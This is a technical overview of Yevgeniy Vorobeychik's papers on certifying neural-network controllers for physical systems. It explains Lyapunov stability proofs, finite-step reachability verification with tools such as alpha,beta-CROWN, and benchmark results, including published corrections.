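# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's work on verified safe reinforcement learning and neural Lyapunov control

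## What it means to certify a neural controller

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis. Since 2023 he and his co-authors have published a series of papers on neural networks that control physical systems such as drones, cars and aircraft, and on computer proofs that those networks behave as intended. He came to this subject from other fields. His university page, *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*, dates his arrival there to 2018 and lists game-theoretic models of security and adversarial machine learning among his main fields.

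A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the state of a system to an action. The state is a list of numbers, which for a drone might include its position, tilt and speeds, and the action might be the thrust of each rotor. Engineers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts a neural network towards those that earn more reward. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee that the system will settle or stay within its limits.

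Testing is the usual substitute for certification, but tests can miss rare failures. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) simulated a drone moving in a vertical plane. Their neural controller brought it to a hover from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states. With only 1,000 starts, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

To certify a controller is to prove something about every state in a region, including the states nobody tried. Vorobeychik is an author of four papers that do this, and each proves a different thing:

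- Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, prove that a learned controller brings the system from every state of a computed region into a small box around the target.
- Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, certify a function that marks out a safe set, rather than any single controller: at every point on the edge of the set, some permitted action keeps the system inside.
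- Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove that a system which starts anywhere in a given set stays out of the forbidden states for K steps.
- Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, put a lower bound on the probability that a camera-guided vehicle, started at random, stays safe for K steps under every image that a generative network can produce along the way.

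Junlin Wu, a former doctoral student of Vorobeychik's, co-wrote all four papers. Andrew Clark and Yiannis Kantaros worked on the Lyapunov paper, Clark and Hongchao Zhang on the barrier paper, and Kantaros, Xinhang Ma and Hussein Sibai on the camera paper. All five were at Washington University. Huan Zhang, the second author of the 2024 paper, is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and co-leads the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verification program that paper relies on.

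### Stability and safety

In three of the four papers time runs in steps. At step t the controller π reads the state x(t) and picks the action π(x(t)), and a dynamics model f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

The model f may be a set of equations from physics or a neural network fitted to data. Either way, the proofs are about f and apply to the real machine only as far as f describes it. The barrier paper instead works in continuous time, where f gives the rate at which the state changes.

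Stability means that the system settles at a target, such as a hover at a chosen point. Safety means that it never enters a forbidden set, such as the space behind a wall. Neither implies the other. A drone can fly through forbidden airspace before settling into a hover, and a drone that circles an empty room forever is safe but never settles.

Proofs of stability usually go through a Lyapunov function, a stand-in for energy. Put the target at x = 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function for the loop on a region R if

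1. V(0) = 0;
2. V(x) > 0 for every other x in R;
3. V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every x in R except 0.

The exception in the third line is necessary, because a system at rest on its target stays there and V has nowhere left to fall. (Wu and colleagues print the condition in 2023 without the exception, a slip, since no controller that holds the system at its target could satisfy it.)

For example, without control, the state of the one-dimensional system f(x, u) = 1.2x + u moves 20% further from 0 at each step. With the controller π(x) = −0.7x, the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and V(x) = |x| meets all three conditions, since V halves at each step.

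Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove that a system that meets these conditions converges to the target. V only falls, so a system that starts in a sublevel set, the set of states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c, stays in it. V also cannot fall below zero, so its values approach a limit. If that limit were positive, the system would remain some distance from the target, in a closed and bounded region where the drop in V per step is continuous and positive and therefore has a positive minimum γ. V would then lose at least γ at every step and fall below the limit after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. So the limit is zero, and the system converges to the target because V is zero only there.

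In discrete time, a system can jump over the border of R and land where nobody has checked V, whereas a continuous trajectory has to cross the border to leave. The proof must therefore also show that a single step from the sublevel set always ends inside R, and the 2023 Lyapunov paper includes this requirement in its definitions. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system is certain to settle. It is normally smaller than the region on which the three conditions hold. Dai and colleagues, for example, warn that their verified box is not a region of attraction, because trajectories may leave it.

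Certification is also numerically difficult close to the target. In the example above, the drop is half of |x|, so it shrinks to 0 as x approaches 0, and programs that use rounded numbers cannot easily confirm a strict inequality with such a small margin. Vorobeychik and his co-authors therefore use a relaxed condition, ε-stability, which they check only outside a small box around the target.

Safety proofs take one of two routes. The first, forward invariance, requires a set D that contains no forbidden state and a proof that whenever x is in D, f(x, π(x)) is also in D. This condition covers a single step, but by induction it extends to all time. The hard part is to find D. Most researchers who train provably safe controllers have taken this route, though Wu and colleagues call it "extremely challenging to employ beyond the simplest dynamics" in the 2024 paper.

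Finite-horizon reachability doesn't need such a set. One starts with a set S₀ of starting states, computes the set S₁ of all states the system can reach from it in one step, then S₂, and so on up to S_K. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system has K-step verified safety. The proof doesn't cover step K+1, so a car verified for 50 steps may still go off the road at step 51. That can be enough for a short task, such as the 2024 paper's example of a drone that needs 50 steps to get through a field of obstacles.

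### Checking a network on every input

Both kinds of proof reduce to checking whether a box of inputs contains any x for which a certain output is on the wrong side of a threshold. For the third Lyapunov condition, this output is V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x), and for reachability it is the system's position after k steps.

ReLU networks suit such questions because each neuron passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we know the sign of every neuron's input, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and finding its largest value on the patch of input space where those signs hold is routine. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ such patches. Exact methods such as mixed-integer linear programming search through them and discard many at once. Dai and colleagues note that the work can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, though in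 practice discarding patches avoids much of it.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer given enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Soundness still comes first in safety work, and the field's annual competition scores its entrants accordingly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, looks for violations at well-spread sample points and reports that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes that verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". Taking more samples would not make it sound. Zhang and colleagues construct a barrier function that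 passes the standard check wherever its slope exists but fails at a kink, and a random sample has zero probability of landing on a kink.

The sound method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. Let x range over [−1, 1] and consider ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with a separate neuron for each term. Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic computes a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The true value is always 0. The bounds are correct but loose because the method does not track that both terms depend on the same x. If safety required the output to stay below 0.6, the property would be true, but interval arithmetic would fail to prove it.

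Linear bound propagation, the core of α,β-CROWN, uses bounds that are linear functions of x instead of constants. On [−1, 1] the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The difference of the two neurons is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this reaches 1, no better than before. With α = ½ the x cancels and the bound is ½, and by symmetry the lower bound is −½. This proves that the output stays below 0.6. The α in the program's name refers to these slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

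The program closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem, a technique known as branch and bound. For x ≤ 0 both neurons output 0, and for x ≥ 0 both output x, so the difference is exactly 0 in each half. The β part of the program uses the information from such splits when it computes the bounds. In a large network each split settles only one neuron, so the number of subproblems can become very large, and a verifier with a fixed compute limit has to stop while its bounds are still loose. This affects reachability most, because a loop of k steps amounts to a network k times as deep. Still, the approach scales better than its rivals, and α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. That year's benchmarks included a Lyapunov-stability problem from the α,β-CROWN team for a neural controller of a planar drone.

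No on-off pattern makes a sine linear, and sines appear in the equations of even a simple pendulum. α,β-CROWN can draw bounding lines around a sine too, though the bounds are somewhat looser. The solver dReal handles such functions directly. Its user writes the opposite of the desired property as a logical formula, such as "somewhere in this region V is not positive or does not fall", and dReal searches the entire region for a solution. It either proves that no solution exists, which proves the property, or returns a point that satisfies the formula up to a small tolerance δ. Because of the tolerance, such a point may be a false alarm, but "no solution" is always right. The search can be slow, and Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that solvers of this type scale poorly on the discrete-time conditions in their work.

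### Earlier work: Chang and Dai

Vorobeychik's group took up the method from *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), which alternates between two programs, a learner and a falsifier. The learner uses gradient descent to adjust a controller and a neural candidate for V, to reduce the violation of the Lyapunov conditions on a sample of states. The falsifier, dReal, then searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state at which a condition fails. Any counterexample joins the sample, and the learner starts again. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no counterexamples remain, which yields a stable controller and its certificate. False alarms do no harm, because they only give the learner extra states to train on.

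On problems such as balancing a pendulum and landing an aircraft, Chang and colleagues obtained regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator, the textbook controller that treats the system as linear near its target. On the two hardest of their four benchmarks, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so they proved a slightly weaker result there. In almost every case, the controller was linear and only V was a neural network. They could not use ReLU networks for V because the third condition, in continuous time, concerns V's rate of change, which is undefined at the network's kinks.

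A continuous-time certificate can also fail to hold when the controller acts in steps, as any controller that needs time to compute must. Suppose the state x changes at rate u and the controller sets u = −3x. In continuous time, x² falls steadily and the system settles at 0. If the controller instead updates once per second and holds u constant between updates, x becomes x − 3x = −2x after one second, so the state changes sign and doubles in size with each update.

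In 2021, Dai and colleagues moved to discrete time and used ReLU-type networks for the controller, for V (apart from a simple added term) and for the dynamics model, which they fitted to simulated physics. This makes the third Lyapunov condition piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can check it exactly and return the state with the worst violation. Computing time rose steeply with the size of the system. The pendulum, with two state variables, took 8.4 seconds with the faster of their two training methods. A drone in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, took 65.7 hours with one method and timed out after five days with the other.

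The drone example also showed the weakness of using a learned model of the dynamics. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver, so they accepted an error about a hundred times that in their other examples. In simulated flights, V fell at every step under the network, as they had proved it would, but it sometimes rose under the actual equations of motion. The drone still reached its hover in their simulations, but they had no proof that it always would.

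In 2023, Wu and colleagues called neural dynamics "an assumption that rarely holds in real systems" and built their verifier for ordinary equations of motion instead. A year later, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik made that assumption themselves, arguing that ReLU networks can represent many known systems exactly or approximately. Where the match is only approximate, their safety proofs don't account for the difference between the network and the physical system, which Dai and colleagues also saw with their drone.

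## Proving stability: neural Lyapunov control in discrete time

In 2023, Wu and colleagues set out to prove stability for neural controllers that act in discrete time on systems governed by ordinary equations of motion. They relaxed the Lyapunov conditions near the target, built a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), and wrote a training algorithm, DITL, that finds most counterexamples with a method that needs less computation.

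### ε-stability

Call the set of states whose coordinates are all smaller than ε in absolute value the ε-box. A function V and a controller π are ε-stable on a region R if

1. V(0) = 0;
2. V(x) > 0 for every x in R outside the ε-box;
3. for some fixed ζ > 0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < −ζ for every x in R outside the ε-box.

Theorem 2.2 of the paper sets out what follows. It assumes that R is closed and bounded and that f, V and π are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. ReLU networks always have this property. The system must start in a sublevel set of V from which a single step never leaves R. Finally, π(0) must lie within c₁ε, for some constant c₁, of the action that holds the system at its target. Then:

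- (i) The system reaches the ε-box after finitely many steps.
- (ii) If ε is small enough, V eventually stays at or below c₂ε, where c₂ depends on the Lipschitz constants, and the system returns to the ε-box again and again.
- (iii) For any distance η, a small enough ε ensures that the system eventually stays within η of the target.

Part (i) holds because V falls by more than ζ per step as long as the system is outside the box. After k steps outside the box, V is therefore below V(x₀) − kζ, which is zero or less once k reaches V(x₀)/ζ. But V is positive outside the box, so the system must have entered it by then.

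In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x and V = |x|, each step halves |x|. With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.04, V falls by at least 0.05 per step outside the box, so the conditions hold. From x = 1, the proof gives a bound of 1/0.04 = 25 steps to reach the box. The system actually reaches it in four, as x goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and then 0.0625. The bound is loose because it assumes V falls by only ζ at every step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, instead requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value at each step. With κ = 0.5, the same argument gives a bound of four steps.

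Part (iii) concerns what happens as ε shrinks. For one trained controller and one value of ε, the result is weaker than true convergence. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, which reuses the 2023 verifier, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out that a proof that leaves out a neighbourhood of the target does not establish convergence to the target itself.

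### The verifier

The verifier checks conditions 2 and 3 by searching for counterexamples. For condition 3, it searches for a state x in R, outside the ε-box, with V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≥ −ζ. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds.

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, plus variables that must be whole numbers, so each ReLU needs a translation. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between L < 0 and U > 0. In the version that Ledesma Martin and Pauli write out, z = p − s, and a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, controls the two parts:

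0 ≤ p ≤ U·a and 0 ≤ s ≤ −L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, then s = 0 and p = z. If a = 0, then p = 0 and z = −s, which is zero or negative. Either way, p equals ReLU(z).

L and U must be true bounds on the neuron's output. If U is too small, the solver excludes every state where the output exceeds it, including any counterexamples among them. No single large number is safe for all networks, because any V that meets the Lyapunov conditions still meets them when multiplied by a constant above 1. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the bounds for each network by interval arithmetic.

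The equations of motion are harder, since f may contain sines and products. They cut R into smaller boxes and, on each box, replace the equation for the next state with two inequalities that keep it between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on f. For any f with Lipschitz constant λ, these bounds can be f's value at a corner of the box, plus or minus λ times the distance from that corner, summed over the coordinates. Where f is convex or concave in one coordinate and monotone in the others, a chord on one side and a tangent on the other give much tighter bounds. For the pendulum, whose only nonlinear term is the sine of its angle, they take the bounding lines from α,β-CROWN.

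These inequalities also allow next states that f would never produce. If the solver finds no solution, the condition is still proved for the true f, but any solution it finds may be spurious. The program tests each one on the true equations, and if the violation disappears, it splits the box and tries again with tighter bounds.

### Level sets for a system that jumps

Suppose R is the interval [−1, 1] and V(x) = |x| inside it, but V(1.5) = 0.3. A neural V could easily have such a dip outside the region on which it was trained. If the system jumps from 0.8 to 1.5, V falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and condition 3 holds. Yet the system has left R and may never return.

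The usual continuous-time rule accepts every state in R where V is below its minimum on the edge of R, which is 1 here. In discrete time, this rule would wrongly accept the state 0.8.

Wu and colleagues minimise V over a thick shell instead. Let R be the box of half-width γ, and let B be a number at least as large as any coordinate the system can reach from R in one step. Their Problem (4) is to

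minimise V(x) over all x whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, lies between γ and B.

They then certify the states in R with V(x) ≤ ρ, for a ρ just below this minimum. V falls on any step from such a state outside the ε-box, so the next state cannot be in the shell, where V is larger. The choice of B also prevents the next state from being beyond the shell, so it must be in R. In the example, the minimum is at most 0.3, which excludes the state 0.8. For steps that start inside the ε-box, they also require γ to be large enough relative to ε and the Lipschitz constants.

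### The DITL training loop

DITL starts from a controller that already roughly works, usually the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). For path tracking, the researchers also tried a network they had trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for staying near the target. DITL first trains V with this controller fixed, then trains both networks together in rounds.

Within a round, the program draws random states from R and uses gradient steps to move each one toward a worse violation of the conditions. It clips any state that leaves R back to the edge. The states that end in a violation are the new counterexamples. Each training batch contains these, every counterexample the MILP solver has found so far, and a random sample from a buffer of random states and older counterexamples. The random states keep V and the controller from deteriorating in parts of R with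 few counterexamples.

The main term of the loss is ReLU(V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + η), which is zero once V falls by at least η in one step. Vorobeychik and his coauthors make V positive in one of two ways. For cartpole, they remove the constant terms from V's network, which forces V(0) = 0, and penalise a negative lower bound on V over the whole region, computed with α,β-CROWN. For the pendulum, they keep the constant terms, use V(x) − V(0) as the Lyapunov function, and penalise states where this difference is not clearly above zero.

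DITL runs the full MILP verifier at the end of each round because gradient search can miss violations. If the verifier finds a counterexample, another round begins, and the loop is not guaranteed to end. If it finds none, DITL returns the two networks, and ε-stability is guaranteed.

### Results on four benchmarks

The benchmarks are an inverted pendulum (two state variables), a vehicle that follows a circular path (two), a cart that balances a pole (cartpole, four) and a drone that takes off and lands in a vertical plane (PVTOL, six). ε is 0.1 in all of them. The baselines are LQR, the sum-of-squares method for polynomial systems, the 2019 method of Chang and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Zhou and colleagues for systems with unknown dynamics. The table shows averages over ten runs for the randomized methods, and a failed run counts as a region of size 0.

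| Method | Pendulum: region | Time | Success | Path tracking: region | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 14 | under 1 s | yes | 1.02 | under 1 s | yes |
| Sum of squares | 6 | under 1 s | yes | 1.8 | under 1 s | yes |
| Chang and colleagues | 13 | 519 s | 20% | 1.4 | 151 s | 80% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 821 s | 30% | 0.1 | 925 s | 10% |
| DITL from LQR | 61 | 8.1 s | 100% | 8 | 9.8 s | 100% |
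| DITL from PPO | – | – | – | 9 | 14 s | 100% |

The 14 seconds exclude PPO training, which took another 155 seconds. Without a torque limit, Chang and colleagues' method succeeded on the pendulum in every run, in 28 seconds on average, with a region of 11.

On cartpole, DITL succeeded in every run, taking 0.9 hours on average, with a region of attraction of 0.021. No baseline produced a proof within two hours. On PVTOL, Wu and colleagues reported that DITL also succeeded in every run, taking 13 hours on average, with a region of attraction of 0.011, and that no baseline succeeded.

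Two ablations of DITL show that gradient search helps even on the pendulum, the easiest problem, and that the MILP verifier helps on the harder ones. The first removes gradient search and uses the MILP solver to find all the counterexamples. DITL then takes over 300 seconds on the pendulum and succeeds in 80% of runs, and on path tracking it succeeds in only 10%. The second keeps gradient search but replaces MILP with dReal. On the pendulum, this version is slightly faster (6.0 seconds versus 8.1) and finds a similar region of attraction. On path tracking, its success rate drops to 60% when initialized with LQR and to zero with PPO, and it runs out of time on cartpole and PVTOL.

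### Checking the results

The PVTOL result is invalid because of an error in the published code, which Yang, Dai and colleagues reported in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). The verifier was meant to skip only the ε-box, where all six coordinates are below 0.1, but it skipped every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1. This left about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) of the intended region unchecked. The code's owners corrected the error in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training. They did verify DITL's models for the other three systems with α,β-CROWN, which took 129 seconds for cartpole, compared with 448 for the MILP verifier.

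The region sizes are volumes in the units of the state variables. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation, taken from the 2023 paper, as the share of grid points in the certified set times the volume of the box. DITL therefore certifies about 11% of the checked box for the pendulum, 25% for path tracking and 0.13% for cartpole. The PVTOL figure would have been 0.02%. The cartpole region has the same volume as a four-dimensional cube of half-width 0.19, and the proof shows that the system gets from that region into a cube of half-width 0.1.

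Once the cartpole system is in that cube, the theorem may give no further guarantee. Part (ii) applies only if a box of half-width c₂ε fits inside the checked region, and c₂ is at least as large as the controller's Lipschitz constant. Cartpole training starts from an LQR controller that multiplies the four state variables by 1, 2.4, 34.4 and 10.7, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of about 48. For that controller, with ε = 0.1, c₂ε is at least 4.8, but the checked region has a half-width of 1. Unless training reduced the Lipschitz constant about fivefold, only part (i) applies.

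All these proofs apply to a model that advances in 0.05-second steps and treats rates of change as constant within each step. At the edge of the checked region, the pendulum turns at 12 radians per second, or 0.6 radians per step, which is enough to noticeably change the torque from gravity. Wu and colleagues do not bound the resulting error. Their pendulum is also easy to control, because the motor can apply about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

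The two neural baselines come from continuous-time work, so their regions are for a different model. Both also had a smaller region to work with than DITL did. On path tracking, Wu and colleagues ran the method of Chang and colleagues on a disc of radius 1.5, whose area of 7.1 is less than DITL's average. A larger disc might not have helped, since the success rate had already fallen from 100% at radius 1 to 80% at radius 1.5. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found a separate fault in that method's public code for this benchmark. The code forces the steering to zero on the path, but a vehicle on a circle has to keep turning, so the target is not an equilibrium and the certificate is invalid. DITL's lead over the neural methods on path tracking is therefore less informative than its lead over LQR and sum of squares.

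### Later methods on the same systems

DITL requires V to fall everywhere in the checked box, including the parts outside the certified region. Yang and colleagues require this only where V is below the threshold ρ, but they also require the next state to stay in the box. This lets the certified region run along the box's edges. In their example, every state in a square moves 10% closer to the centre at each step, so the whole square is safe. With V as the squared distance from the centre, the older method can certify at most the largest disc inside the square, which covers only 79% of it. They also write that the regions certified by earlier methods, including DITL, may not be invariant because those methods minimise V on the edge of the box. This is wrong for DITL, which minimises V over the shell.

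On a six-dimensional planar drone, gradient search kept finding counterexamples throughout training with the old condition. Switching to the new condition led to a proof, which took 1.1 hours to verify.

Shi and colleagues later changed the training by dividing the box into small cells and training the networks to reduce the verifier's bound on the worst violation in each cell. They split the difficult cells during training. DITL and its successor train on single states, which can produce networks that meet the conditions but are slow to verify. The cell-based method cut verification time to 49 seconds for the planar drone and 2.7 seconds for cartpole. It also produced a certified PVTOL controller, the result that the 2023 paper had claimed.

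Li and colleagues returned to continuous time. They train V towards a function that, by a theorem of Zubov, approaches 1 exactly at the border of the true region of attraction. This gives them a running estimate of that border, so they can sample states on both sides of it and enlarge the training box as more trajectories converge. They compared their method with the earlier ones, using five runs for each of the newer methods and the published averages for DITL:

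| Method | Pendulum | Path tracking | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITL | 61 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Yang and colleagues | 71 | 24 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 488 | 15 | 0.93 (20% success) |
| Li and colleagues | 2,947 | 122 | 306 |

Results vary considerably between runs. Shi and colleagues had measured a region of 239 for Yang and colleagues' pendulum model, more than three times the average here. The values in the last row exceed the volumes of the entire boxes that DITL checked (576, 36 and 16), but they are for a controller that reacts continuously. The cartpole proof took 21 hours.

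Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept the 2023 verifier and varied the form of V. Their best network lies between two quadratic functions by design, so it is always positive away from the target. On the pendulum, its certified region averaged 132, compared with 40 for an ordinary ReLU network. Extending the checked box without retraining raised that average to 821. A plain quadratic V with a neural controller also had larger certified regions than the ordinary network: 60 on the pendulum, and 12 compared with 10 on path tracking. After extension, its path-tracking region reached 56, larger than that of any neural V. At least in two dimensions, using a neural network for V probably contributed little to DITL's large regions.

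Scaling to larger systems remains the main obstacle. For their PVTOL and planar-drone controllers, Li and colleagues could only use gradient steps to search for counterexamples to convergence, and for a drone with twelve state variables they relied on simulated flights. In 2024, Wu and Vorobeychik turned to proofs over a fixed number of steps, which need no Lyapunov function.

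## Proving safety for a fixed number of steps: verified safe reinforcement learning

Verified safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a controller π to earn as much reward as possible while provably avoiding the forbidden states for the first K steps. The system may start anywhere in a box S₀, and its dynamics model is a ReLU network. The problem is to maximise the expected reward, with later rewards discounted, subject to two conditions:

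1. in simulation, the expected cost of safety violations stays within a limit d, which they set to zero;
2. for every starting state x(0) in S₀, there is a proof that x(1), …, x(K) are all safe.

Condition 1 concerns the whole episode, which lasts 500 steps in the experiments, but the program checks it only on sampled trajectories.

Because Wu and colleagues proved safety for only a fixed number of steps, they did not have to find a forward-invariant set and could use α,β-CROWN during training. The bounds it computes are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the controller to tighten them.

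### The cost of a region

To train against the bounds, VSRL needs a number for how far a set of reachable states extends into the forbidden ones. Suppose the system must avoid the interval [a, b], and the verifier has shown that after k steps its position lies in [l, u]. The cost is

C = max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

which is positive if the two intervals overlap and zero if they don't. If the forbidden interval is [2, 3] and the reachable interval is [1.5, 2.2], the cost is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the reachable interval is [1.0, 1.9], the first factor is zero and so is the cost.

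Gradient descent on this cost also moves the interval toward safety by the shorter route. In the example, lowering u by a small amount reduces the cost by 1.5 times that amount, while raising l by the same amount reduces it by only 0.2 times. Training therefore mainly lowers u, the upper end, back below 2.

### Raising the horizon step by step

Training starts from a controller produced by an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The program divides S₀ into small box-shaped cells, mainly along the coordinates that matter for safety, such as a drone's position and tilt. It then works through K phases. In phase k, it bounds the states reachable from each cell after k steps and trains the controller on the cells whose bounds overlap the forbidden states. It moves to the next phase when no such cells remain or after a fixed number of rounds.

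This order helps because the bounds loosen as k grows. When the program reaches step 40, for example, it has already trained the controller to keep the bounds tight for the first 39 steps.

Training for a later step can also undo safety at an earlier one. At the end of each phase, the program therefore stores every cell whose bounds came within a set margin of the forbidden states, together with the step number. These stored cells stay in the loss for the rest of training:

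L = L_RL + λ · L_bound

L_bound = C(bounds at step k for the failing cells) + Σ C(bounds at step i for each cell stored at step i)

L_RL is the usual loss of the safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The weight λ is the smaller of a fixed cap and a · L_RL / L_bound, for a constant a. When λ is below the cap, the second term, λ · L_bound, equals a · L_RL, so training continues to tighten the bounds even when the remaining overlap is small.

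### Bounding several steps at a time

Computing gradients through an 80-step loop takes more memory than a typical GPU has. VSRL divides the horizon into stretches of several steps. It computes a box that contains all states the system could reach by the end of one stretch and uses that box as the starting set for the next. Gradients pass only through the last stretch, so memory use depends on the length of that stretch and not on K.

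The bounds can be looser as a result, because a box leaves out how the coordinates depend on each other. For example, suppose a system rotates every state by 45° around the origin at each step and starts in an upright square of half-width 1. After one step, the rotated square fits into an upright box of half-width 1.41. Restarting from that box gives a half-width of 2 after the second step, although the true states again fill a square of half-width 1. Bounding both steps together gives the exact answer, because two 45° rotations make a 90° rotation.

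Wu and colleagues give another reason for using stretches longer than one step. A controller trained only for step k may be safe at that step but moving towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it at step k+1. Training several steps ahead makes the controller less likely to get stuck in that situation.

In their ablation, they timed 20 training epochs on a single cell with and without the division into stretches. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, training took 24.8 seconds with the division and 185.5 seconds without it. For a drone in three dimensions with an 8-step horizon, it took 49.9 seconds with the division and 403.6 seconds without it. At five steps, the division made almost no difference.

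### One controller for each group of starting states

After the curriculum, some cells may still fail the full K-step check. VSRL stores the controller with the cells for which it has been proved safe, then groups the failing cells by type of violation. With two obstacles there are up to three groups: cells that may lead to a collision with one obstacle, with the other, or with both. For each group, VSRL fine-tunes a copy of the controller, checks it, and stores it with any newly proved cells. It then repeats the process with the cells that still fail. Later training cannot undo a proof because the stored controllers never change. When the system runs, its starting state determines which controller it uses for the whole run.

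The loop ends only when every cell has been proved safe, which may never happen. If a collision is unavoidable from some starting state, no controller can be proved safe there, and the bounds for some cells may stay too loose however long training continues. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the number of safety constraints, but Wu and colleagues expect far fewer groups in practice because a pretrained controller rarely violates many constraints at once.

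### Results on five tasks

The tasks are to keep a car in its lane, drive a car past five moving obstacles, and fly a drone past five obstacles in three settings. The six baselines are safe reinforcement learning methods that train without a verifier. The table gives the largest number of steps for which α,β-CROWN could prove safety from all of S₀, and the average reward over ten episodes. The baseline verified for the most steps is often not the one with the highest reward.

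| Task | State variables | Steps proved: VSRL | Steps proved: best baseline | VSRL controllers | Reward: VSRL | Reward: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 50 | 13 | 2 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | not stated | 122 | 145 |

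In lane following, the tenfold lead comes from very few starting states. RESPO, a baseline that estimates reachability during training, produced a controller with an 80-step proof for 99.8% of the regions in S₀, but the proof for all of S₀ covered only 7 steps. VSRL's proof also covered the remaining 0.2%, but its controller earned much less reward. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from driving at the target speed in the middle of the lane. Over 500 steps, a total reward of 383 corresponds to a constant distance of 0.27, and a total of 214 corresponds to 0.85.

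VSRL's lead is larger in the drone tasks. With fixed obstacles in two dimensions, the baseline PPO-PID produced a controller that was safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove it safe from any region of starting states because the bounds on its behaviour were too loose. VSRL trains controllers whose safety can also be proved. In vehicle avoidance, by contrast, the baselines had many real failures. None was safe for 50 steps from more than 94.2% of sampled starts, so no verifier could have certified them for all of S₀.

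The extra controllers mattered most for the 3D drone, where VSRL could prove 15-step safety for only 74.7% of the regions with a single controller. In the three other tasks that used several controllers, a single one covered between 96.9% and 99.0% of the regions.

### What the proofs cover

Since episodes last 500 steps, the proofs cover 16% of an episode in lane following, 10% in the next three tasks and 3% for the 3D drone. The drone models advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. In the task with moving obstacles, each obstacle takes the whole episode to complete its path and moves only 1 to 3 centimetres during the second covered by the proof.

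Still, the drones could crash within these times. In the 3D task, the obstacle that represents the ground is 5 centimetres below the lowest starting position. A drone that started there with its rotors off would hit the ground in about a tenth of a second, or five steps.

The published coordinates for this task probably differ slightly from those used in the experiment. The starting box touches another obstacle at x = 0.5. A level drone that starts there and drifts towards the obstacle at the permitted 0.05 metres per second would be inside it one step later. If the 10 million test starts were sampled uniformly, about a thousand should have failed this way, but Wu and colleagues report no failures.

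For the rest of the episode, the evidence for safety comes from those tests. In each task, the researchers sampled 10 million starting states and found no violation in 500 steps, which they call "a perfect safety record". If more than 3 in 10 million starting states led to a violation, a sample this large would have had less than a 5% chance of containing none. That bound applies only to starting states drawn in the same way and to the network model, and some starting states could still be unsafe even if the failure rate is lower.

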